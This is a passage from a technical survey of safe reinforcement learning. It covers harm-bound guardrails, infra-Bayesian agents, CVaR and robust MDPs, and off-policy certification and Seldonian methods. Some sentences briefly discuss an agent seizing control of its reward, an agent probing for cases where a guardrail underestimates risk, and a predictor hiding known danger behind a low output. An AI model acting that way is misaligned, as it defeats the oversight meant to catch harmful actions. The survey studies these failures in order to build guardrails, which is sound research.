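To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the average reward. Each possible list was a theory, so there were 1,024 theories, all with the same prior. Rewards included random noise with a variance of 1. The bandit exploded and the episode ended if a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best action. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

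For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory and rejected any action whose real probability of harm exceeded a limit C. It prevented nearly all explosions when C was small but not at C = 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk lead to an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

The results for the sharper bound depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over all theories and had no guarantee.

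With 1,024 equally probable theories, a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005, and the guarantee is vacuous for any α above about 0.001. In practice, for larger values of α, the bound exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but those overestimates came mainly from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

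### When no hypothesis is true

These results all assume realizability, which here means that the true environment is one of the models with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when this assumption fails, in which a coin is fair but the learner considers only two theories, such as "90 per cent heads" and "90 per cent tails".

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "90 per cent heads" by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds roughly 10⁹⁵ to 1 for one theory or the other. The learner is almost certain of a false theory, and if the tosses continue forever, it will switch between the two theories infinitely often.

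Suppose tails means harm and more heads than tails have come up so far. A guardrail then estimates the risk of harm at 10 per cent when it is really 50 per cent. The harm bound gives no protection because it divides by the prior probability of the true model, which is zero.

A designer can make realizability more likely by adding models. Cohen and Hutter suggest a list of essentially all environments that a program could simulate, which they consider broad enough to make the assumption innocuous. But the priors have to add up to 1, so a longer list usually gives the true model a smaller prior. If the prior halves with every bit and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. At δ = 0.05, the sharper harm bound then has to include every theory with a posterior above about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and almost any action will be disastrous under one of them.

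In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider realizability implausible for agents in the open world. They expect that no list a computer can handle will include a complete description of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. This does not contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose list plausibly contains the truth but is far too long for any computer to search.

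### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption by allowing incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent evaluates each policy under the member least favourable to it and picks the policy with the best result. Robust MDPs apply the same rule to sets of transition probabilities.

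A hypothesis of this kind can be true without describing the whole world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that cover only one recommended action in each state. They set a lower limit on the expected sum of that action's reward and a score for the next state. The designer has to get this limit right, but the hypotheses don't restrict the results of any other action.

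Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a bandit with two actions. The chance of a reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for action 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for action 2, and an unknown and possibly hostile process could change both chances at every step. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always takes action 2, even if action 1 has a better record, since an adversary could have produced that record to mislead it. A Bayesian agent's choice would depend on its prior over the possible chances. With a uniform prior, it would also take action 2.

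Worst-case planning can lead an agent to abandon a good plan halfway through, when an observation changes which distribution is worst. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by recording the value of outcomes that are no longer possible. The agent stores each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan with total reward f at

λE_μ[f] + b.

Suppose the plan earns 1 on a dry floor, and the robot finds the floor wet. Before rescaling, a distribution that gave a 70 per cent chance of a dry floor gets a new scale of 0.3 and an offset of 0.7, while one that gave a 10 per cent chance gets a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1. The robot still compares total values, as it did when it made the plan. With only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

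In another test, one action gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the first action also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The regret figures are consistent with 100 choices per run and a 1 per cent chance of that loss each time the agent took the first action in a risky world. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

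| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. This was close to 40, the regret of an agent that always takes the worse action in a safe world, so the infra-Bayesian agent gave up almost all of the available advantage. Worst-case planning is worth this loss only if the designer has little confidence in any prior or cares much more about catastrophes than about ordinary reward.

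These are toy problems with no states, so neither test includes a trap state. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly, and that extending the method to many states, long lists of hypotheses and neural networks is an open problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound is part of "guaranteed safe AI", a broader programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, a guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, a specification of which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks policies or actions against the specification. The harm bound would serve as a verifier. Bengio and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the programme can be carried out.

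The exact posterior takes too much computation for any rich list of theories, so recent proposals train a neural network to estimate it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. It can serve as a guardrail for another AI by rejecting actions whose estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so the guardrail may also reject questions with extremely improbable premises.

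Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for this design. The training data distinguish between established facts and claims that somebody made, so that the network learns what is likely to be true instead of what people tend to say. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A network could still turn out to be dangerous, meaning that it underestimates risks so consistently that serious harm gets past the guardrail. Their bound is

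P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not establish either number, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

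Unlike the 2024 harm bound, this bound measures danger by the exact posterior rather than by the real world, so it does not cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The bound still requires realizability, which Bengio and colleagues defend by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. That makes it plausible that some model on the list is right, but it does not make that model easier to find.

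In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer a common objection to quantitative guarantees, that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. They reply that the system can treat the meaning of the specification as uncertain and keep several interpretations. For example, it may be unable to tell "harm occurred" from "the sensors recorded harm", because the two agree as long as the sensors work. With a small enough α, the sharper bound keeps both interpretations until the first failure, so the guardrail can reject an action that would disable the sensors. Cohen and Hutter make a similar but explicitly informal argument that an agent able to seize control of its own reward would expect little reward from doing so under the model in which reward depends on satisfying its operators.

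Another objection is that the theorems assume exact posteriors, while any practical guardrail will use estimates. An agent seeking approval for its actions may find the cases in which the estimated risk is too low. The 2024 paper lists this as an unsolved problem. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues recommended safety margins, and abstaining when the approximation error is large, but their proof does not cover adversarial questions. Setting a margin also requires estimating the network's error, which is as hard as estimating the risk itself when an agent proposes a kind of action absent from the network's training data.

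Critics also doubt whether a predictor's answers reflect what it has learned, since a network might represent a danger internally and still output a low risk. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network has to output the intermediate claims behind a prediction, and that training penalises inconsistencies among them. They concede that this check could miss knowledge the network cannot express in words.

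## Bounds on rare large losses instead of average loss

The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues does not account for the size of an accident. Average loss does, but maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, very bad outcomes (García and Fernández, 2015). Loss here measures how bad an episode is in itself, such as the damage from a fall, not the shortfall against the best policy.

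### Quantile loss, CVaR and maximum loss

Suppose a policy loses 100 in 1 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its mean loss is 1. Three other measures describe its bad outcomes:

- **Quantile loss**, or value at risk, is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. For α = 5 per cent it is 0, because 99 per cent of episodes cost nothing.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average loss over the worst fraction α of episodes. The worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent that lose 100 and another 4 per cent that lose nothing, so the CVaR is 100/5 = 20.
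- **Maximum loss** is the largest loss that can occur, which is 100.

CVaR depends on both the size and the probability of the accident. By contrast, the quantile loss would still be 0 if each accident caused a loss of a million, and the maximum would still be 100 if accidents happened once in a billion episodes. CVaR equals the mean when α is 100 per cent and approaches the maximum as α shrinks. A policy that loses 2 in every episode has a higher average loss than the first policy but a CVaR of only 2.

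The fraction α is unrelated to the failure probability δ, which accounts for the chance that the data are misleading. The first policy's CVaR would be 20 even with perfect data.

A bound on CVaR can still allow disasters. In the corridor where the robot wrecks one parcel in 1,000, the average loss is 0.001 and the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent is 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. With α = 1 per cent, the CVaR is 0.1, so the guarantee excludes the corridor.

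### Why the worst fraction takes more data

Of 1,000 deliveries, only about 50 belong to the worst 5 per cent. The average of those 50 is about as uncertain as any other average of 50 results. Estimating it as precisely as the average over all deliveries therefore requires roughly 1/α times as many deliveries, where α is the fraction in the tail. Here α is 0.05, so the factor is 20.

A more careful argument uses a formula for CVaR that Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, apply to returns. Let X be the total reward of an episode, between 0 and 1, so that higher is better. Then

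CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α },

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of a target b, or 0 if it does not. The best target is the α-quantile of X.

The formula divides the expected shortfall by α, so estimating the CVaR to within ε requires estimating the expected shortfall to within αε. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes on the order of 1/(αε)² episodes, which is 400 times the usual 1/ε² when α = 5 per cent. But the shortfall is zero except in the worst fraction α of episodes, so its variance is at most α. With an inequality that uses the variance, about α/(αε)² = 1/(αε²) episodes are enough, or 20 times the usual number.

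No method can avoid this factor in general. Suppose one action succeeds 95 per cent of the time and another 96 per cent. The worst 5 per cent of the first action's results are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. Successes make up a fifth of the second action's worst 5 per cent, so its CVaR is 0.2. Telling the two actions apart requires on the order of 0.05/0.01² = 500 tries. If their success rates were instead near one half and differed by 0.2, on the order of 25 tries would be enough.

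### Learning to maximise the CVaR of the total reward

Wang, Kallus and Sun use a pair of actions like this to prove that the regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(SAK/α) on some MDP. Regret here is the sum of the shortfalls in CVaR over K episodes.

To maximise the CVaR of its total reward, an agent has to remember how much it has already earned. If its target is three parcels and it has delivered two, it needs one more. Once it has delivered three, its shortfall stays at zero whatever happens later. CVaR-UCBVI therefore adds the remaining target to the state. Like R-MAX, the algorithm is optimistic. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated shortfall, then picks the target and policy with the highest resulting CVaR.

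For arbitrary rewards, Wang, Kallus and Sun proved a regret bound of order √(SAK)/α. They reached the best possible rate, √(SAK/α), only for returns with a continuous distribution whose density stays above a fixed minimum. This condition excludes the delivery robot, because its parcels are either on time or late.

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removes this condition without changing the algorithm. The algorithm picks the target b that maximizes the estimated CVaR, which is b − (estimated shortfall)/α. A target of 0 gives an estimated CVaR of 0, so the maximum is at least 0, and the estimated shortfall at the chosen target is at most αb ≤ α. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its mean, which is at most α plus the estimation error.

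Chen's bound also assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions, and it contains lower-order terms that still grow like 1/α. For a building with ten positions, four moves, 20 steps per delivery, α = 5 per cent and δ = 0.01, the bound with Chen's constants guarantees an average CVaR shortfall below 0.1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁴ deliveries. Without the lower-order terms, the figure would be about 7 × 10¹⁰.

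### Applying CVaR at every step

A policy can have a good CVaR for its total reward and still sometimes enter a catastrophic state. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study iterated CVaR, which applies the measure again at each step:

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V_{h+1}(s′)).

Here s′ is the random next state, so the agent plans for the worst fraction α of next states at every step. Du and colleagues give the example of an unmanned helicopter, where the policy should prevent a crash even if the sensors or controls fail at any moment.

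Suppose the robot slips with probability 5 per cent and, after slipping, falls down the stairs with probability 5 per cent. A fall gives a loss of 100 and happens on average once in 400 deliveries. With α = 5 per cent, the CVaR of the total loss is 5. The iterated CVaR is 100, because the worst 5 per cent of first steps are all slips and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes after a slip are all falls.

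Iterated CVaR is more careful than the CVaR of the total loss for such chains of unlikely events, but not for every risk, although Du and colleagues describe it as the more careful measure. If the robot takes five steps with a 1 per cent chance of falling on each, it falls in 4.9 per cent of deliveries, and the CVaR of the total loss is 98. Iterated CVaR raises each 1 per cent chance to 20 per cent, which gives a loss of only 67.

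Iterated CVaR can be very expensive to learn, because a state that the agent almost never visits can determine the value of a policy. Du and colleagues construct a chain of states in which each leads to the next with a small probability, and only the last offers a real choice. If that probability is 10 per cent and there are six states, one episode in 100,000 reaches the choice. Their algorithm needs at most of the order of

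min{1/w, 1/α^(H−1)} × H³S²A/(α²ε²)

episodes, ignoring logarithms, where w is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy reaches any state at any given step. For α = 5 per cent and H = 20, 1/α^(H−1) is about 5 × 10²⁴, so in practice w decides. Their lower bounds show that some problems really do require this factor.

A simulator that can start from any state removes the need to wait for rare states. For this setting, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) proves an upper bound on the number of samples of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) and a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of roughly 1/α. For α = 5 per cent and γ = 0.95, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs between 380 and 8,000 times as many samples as it would to maximise average reward.

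Other measures have the same difficulty. Entropic risk uses an exponential function to give more weight to worse outcomes. The 2026 paper *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* applies it at every step and gives upper bounds with the same exponential dependence as the known lower bounds.

### The worst path

As α approaches zero, iterated CVaR becomes the worst-path objective, in which the agent maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. The CVaR in the recursion becomes a minimum over all possible next states. Their probabilities no longer matter, so the agent only has to learn which transitions can happen.

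MaxWP, the algorithm of Du and colleagues, treats the next states it has seen as the only possible ones. Its estimates can therefore be too high but never too low. If an action's estimate is too high, the agent keeps taking that action until the missing bad outcome occurs, and that single observation permanently corrects the estimate.

Total regret therefore stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of episodes, but the limit grows like 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. To see a one-in-1,000 transition at least once with 99 per cent confidence, the agent needs about 4,600 tries. The agent cannot distinguish a transition it has not yet seen from an impossible one, so it cannot tell when it has finished learning. If the unseen transition is a fall down the stairs, the robot has to fall once to learn that it is possible.

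Deng and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order SA/p_min for an agent with access to a simulator. The bounds do not depend on the tolerance ε, because the agent either knows which transitions are possible or does not.

### Robust Markov decision processes

These risk measures assume that the probabilities in the model are correct, while a robust MDP allows for errors in them. The designer starts with a reference model, often a simulator, and defines an uncertainty set of transition probabilities around it. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value under any model in the set.

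Most results assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair separately. The robust Bellman equation, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where U(s, a) is the set for that pair. The agent can solve this equation by repeated updating, just as in an ordinary MDP.

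Rectangularity makes the calculation possible but can make the worst case unrealistic. Suppose the robot does not know how slippery the carpet is, and the whole building has the same carpet. A rectangular set still includes a building where the carpet is slippery only where slipping is most harmful.

The shape of the set also matters. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, so a set with radius σ lets the worst case move probability σ from good next states to bad ones. If a move leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and a value of 0 otherwise, a radius of 0.1 lowers its expected value from 9 to 8 in the worst case. The worst case can even move probability to states that have zero probability under the reference model, such as being in a stairwell that the simulator omits. Sets based on the χ² or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depend on ratios of probabilities, exclude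 such states however large the radius.

### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes

CVaR can itself be written as a worst case. Deng and colleagues use its dual form:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here Z is a return and ξ changes the probability of each outcome. For α = 5 per cent, ξ can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. For the policy that loses 100 in 1 per cent of episodes, the worst-case ξ raises that 1 per cent to 20 per cent, which makes the expected loss 20. A designer who chooses α = 5 per cent therefore prepares for a model that understates the probability of disaster by up to a factor of 20.

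Applying this at every step shows that iterated CVaR is the objective of a rectangular robust MDP, in which no transition is more than 1/α times as likely as in the reference model. In the slip-and-fall example, the worst case can multiply the probability by 20 twice, raising it from 1 in 400 to 1. The CVaR of the total reward allows only one factor of 20 for the whole run, but it can apply that factor directly to the runs that contain a fall. It therefore gives the higher loss when the robot risks a fall on each of five steps.

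### Does robustness require more data?

With a simulator of the reference model, an ordinary agent needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Shi and colleagues found that a robust agent may need fewer or more, depending on the shape and size of the uncertainty set.

With total variation, a robust agent never needs more data than it would in an ordinary MDP. In the worst case, the agent can end up in the worst state with probability σ after any action, so good and bad policies differ less in value. With γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the robust values of two states can differ by at most about 4.2, compared with 20 in an ordinary MDP. The agent then needs about a quarter of the usual data, mainly because its choices make less difference in the worst case.

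For χ² sets of radius about 1, robust learning requires more samples than ordinary learning by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here. For KL sets, the best earlier upper bound grew like 1/p_min even when the radius was tiny. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently small radius requires no extra samples. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p_min), the worst-case model can give any possible transition probability 1, and the problem becomes worst-path learning.

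The table compares these requirements for γ = 0.95 and p_min = 0.001, without constants and logarithms.

| Uncertainty set | Samples compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | One quarter |
| χ², radius 1 | 20 times |
| KL, radius 0.1 | Between 2 and 320 times |
| Iterated CVaR, worst 5 per cent | Between 380 and 8,000 times |
| KL, radius 6.9 or more (worst path) | One eighth, for ε = 1 |

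The last figure is low because a p_min of one in 1,000 is fairly large. If p_min were one in a million, worst-path learning would take 125 times as many samples as ordinary learning.

Without a simulator, the agent must reach the important states itself. *ORVIT* (2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs on the order of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples for χ² sets of radius σ, and proves that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Its upper bound for KL sets contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10³⁴⁷ when H is 20 steps. The lower bound does not contain this factor, so the true requirement is unknown. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves that regret can be at least on the order of √(CK), where C measures how much more often a policy may visit a state in the worst-case environment than in the training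 environment.

Cohen and Hutter object that robust MDPs assume approximate knowledge of the transitions everywhere. To get that knowledge from experience, an agent would have to observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### The cost of excessive caution

According to Cohen and Hutter, Heger proposed a learning algorithm in 1994 that plans for the worst possible outcome, and in 2003 Gaskett found in experiments that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. If a ceiling panel could fall on the robot in any corridor, every route has the same worst outcome, however improbable. The worst-path objective then gives the robot no reason to prefer a safe corridor to a dangerous one, or to leave the mail room at all.

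Gaskett suggested a milder rule, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst action with some fixed probability and the best action otherwise. A robot that follows this rule keeps away from the edge of a stairwell, where one wrong move is enough for a fall, but still uses ordinary corridors.

Caution at every step can also add up to extreme caution overall, even when α looks moderate. With α = 5 per cent, iterated CVaR is calculated as if 20 successive mishaps, each with a probability of 5 per cent, were certain. In the reference model, such a run would happen about once in 10²⁶ deliveries.

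If the set only has to cover sampling error, the designer can calculate its size from a confidence interval, and the set shrinks as data accumulate. But even small errors at each step can add up over a run. After 12,700 visits per pair, the interval in the R-MAX example corresponds to a total variation radius of 0.025. With a rectangular set of that size, the worst-case chance of falling in a 20-step delivery is 40 per cent, even if the robot never fell in the data.

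If the set has to cover the difference between a simulator and the real building, more simulated data cannot determine its size. Shi and colleagues note that designers often pick the size by hand. A poor choice can lead the robot to take the more dangerous route. Suppose the robot never falls in the ten-step corridor and falls once in 1,000 trips through the six-step one, which has the stairwell. With a total variation radius of 0.02, the worst case adds a 2 per cent chance of falling to every step. The robot then survives the long corridor with probability 82 per cent and the short one with probability 88 per cent, so it takes the short one. Under iterated CVaR with α = 5 per cent, the long corridor remains safe and the risk in the short one rises to 2 per cent, so the robot takes the long one.

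*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that defining the set of plausible models as a ball around a reference model does not let the designer control which alternatives it includes. The designer can instead list specific models, such as one building with a wet floor and another with an open stairwell. This avoids invented hazards in the long corridor, but it protects the robot only against the listed hazards.

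## Certifying a policy from recorded data

A robust MDP protects against errors in a model, but somebody has to decide how large those errors could be. The owner of a working robot often also has months of records from the current policy. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate the value of a different policy before anyone runs it. Policy certificates, by contrast, come from an agent that is still collecting data.

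### Reweighting old trips

Suppose the old policy picked a corridor at random for each delivery, the short one 10 per cent of the time and the long one 90 per cent. The proposed policy reverses these shares. In 1,000 recorded deliveries, 90 of the 100 parcels sent through the short corridor arrived on time, and so did 720 of the 900 sent through the long one. The proposed policy would make nine times as many short trips and a ninth as many long ones, so its estimated value is

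(90 × 9 + 720 × 1/9) / 1,000 = 0.89.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. When a trip involves T decisions, its weight is a product of T ratios. If R is the trip's total reward and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, the trip contributes

X = R × Π π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t),

where the product runs over the steps t = 1, …, T. The average of X over the recorded trips is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value. The formula does not contain the building's transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel. The owner therefore needs no model of the building, only the probabilities with which each policy picks its actions.

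The method's weakness is that the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions by a fair coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. The ratio at each step is 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's and 0 if it does not. A trip that matches at every step gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million, and all other trips get a weight of zero. With 100,000 recorded trips, there is a 91 per cent chance that none of them matches, and the estimate is then 0 however good the new policy is. If the new policy earns 1 on every trip, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 420 million recorded trips.

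Smaller policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the largest weight is about 38. The average squared weight, which determines how much data the estimate needs, is then 2.2 instead of a million.

### A lower bound that caps the largest weights

The owner cannot tell from an estimate of 0.89 alone how far to trust it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower bound on the new policy's value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

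They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so X is never negative but can be enormous. Their method replaces every X above a threshold c with c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With n trips, and v for the sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

average of min(X, c) − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

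A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap lowers the average too much. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data it is applied to.

Thomas and colleagues compared this bound with three older ones on 100,000 trips of 20 steps in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The average of X was 0.191. The largest X in the data was about 316, although values above a billion were possible.

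| Method | 95 per cent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped weights | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are vacuous, since no value can be below 0. They depend on the largest possible weight, even though no weight in the data was close to it.

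The second test used a simulator that Adobe built from a large company's website data. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With two million recorded visitors, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. With five million, it was 0.0803. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could realistically collect this much data, but a hospital with a few thousand patients could not certify a 12 per cent improvement this way.

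### Replacing a policy only when the bound allows it

The owner usually has to find a better policy as well as evaluate it. Each additional candidate tested on the same data can increase the chance of passing a bad policy, and a search may consider thousands.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by splitting the records:

1. Use a fifth of the trips to find a single candidate that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
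2. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the other four-fifths.
3. If the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the old policy's estimated value, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

When data are scarce, the search mixes each candidate with the old policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy took 40 per cent of the time has a probability between 20 and 70 per cent, so the ratio of its new probability to its old one is at most 1.75.

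The experiments compared three ways of computing the bound. The capped bound makes no false assumptions. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the X values follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values and uses the spread of their averages. The t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ. On mountain car, the capped bound first allowed an improvement after 900 trips, or after 400 when the search limited how far candidates could depart from the old policy. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 trips.

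They then ran the procedure repeatedly, with δ = 0.05, on three problems: a grid of 16 cells, mountain car, and a marketing simulator built from another company's data. The share of policies wrongly declared safe was zero on the grid and in marketing, and below 0.6 per cent on mountain car. The marketing curves average only ten runs each, too few to measure an error rate near 5 per cent. The runs also used a variant that keeps reusing old test data, and its exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. The low error rates are therefore encouraging experimental results for this variant, but they do not follow from the theorem.

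The risk of accepting a bad policy also grows with repeated use. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### Limits on harm as well as reward

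A policy can earn more reward and still do more harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the same procedure to constraints that the user chooses separately from the reward. They called the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, it must satisfy

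P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g measures undesirable behaviour. In their reinforcement learning example, g is the new policy's expected harm minus the old policy's. The user only has to score the harm in a recorded history, for example 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not. The algorithm returns a new policy only if it passes a test on held-out data, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

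They tested this on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy was a bolus calculator, which sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A detailed metabolic simulator supplied one history per day. The harm score measured how much low blood sugar occurred that day, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels.

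The comparison algorithm used importance sampling to pick the policy with the best estimated reward. Although that reward also penalised low blood sugar, the algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it needed between one and five months of data to improve on the initial treatment.

The paper's supplement calls this algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that averages are normally distributed. Its simulation results are therefore stronger evidence than its nominal δ. The constraint also limits only average harm, so it allows individual bad days and any harm the old treatment already caused. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. They add that the framework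 does not prevent harm that the user did not think to specify.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A test on held-out data accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that instead changes the old policy only where the records contain enough evidence. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The algorithm then picks the best of the remaining actions according to a model estimated from the data.

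Suppose a robot's old policy chose among three routes with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the third route has too few records. SPIBB gives 95 per cent to the better of the first two and leaves the third at 5 per cent. If the third route has an open stairwell, the robot will fall there as often as it did before. A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. This variant usually did better in the experiments, but the safety proof does not cover it.

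The main experiment used a grid of 25 cells in which a move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The old policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged the values of the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. An ordinary algorithm that treated its estimated model as correct improved on the old policy on average but sometimes produced terrible policies. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples, and a lucky example could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the old policy's value in nearly all settings. Robust MDPs did badly because they kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never sent it to the goal.

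On random MDPs with a poor old policy, SPIBB was too conservative when data were scarce, and the ordinary algorithm did better. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

The theorem behind SPIBB guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worth at least as much as the old one minus a tolerance, which shrinks as N grows. The experiments used values of N from about 5 to 20. At N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is above 60 on a grid where no policy is worth more than 1. A useful tolerance would require many millions of records per pair. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, set N to 10 because that seemed the best compromise in its experiments. SPIBB's safety in these tests is therefore also an experimental result.

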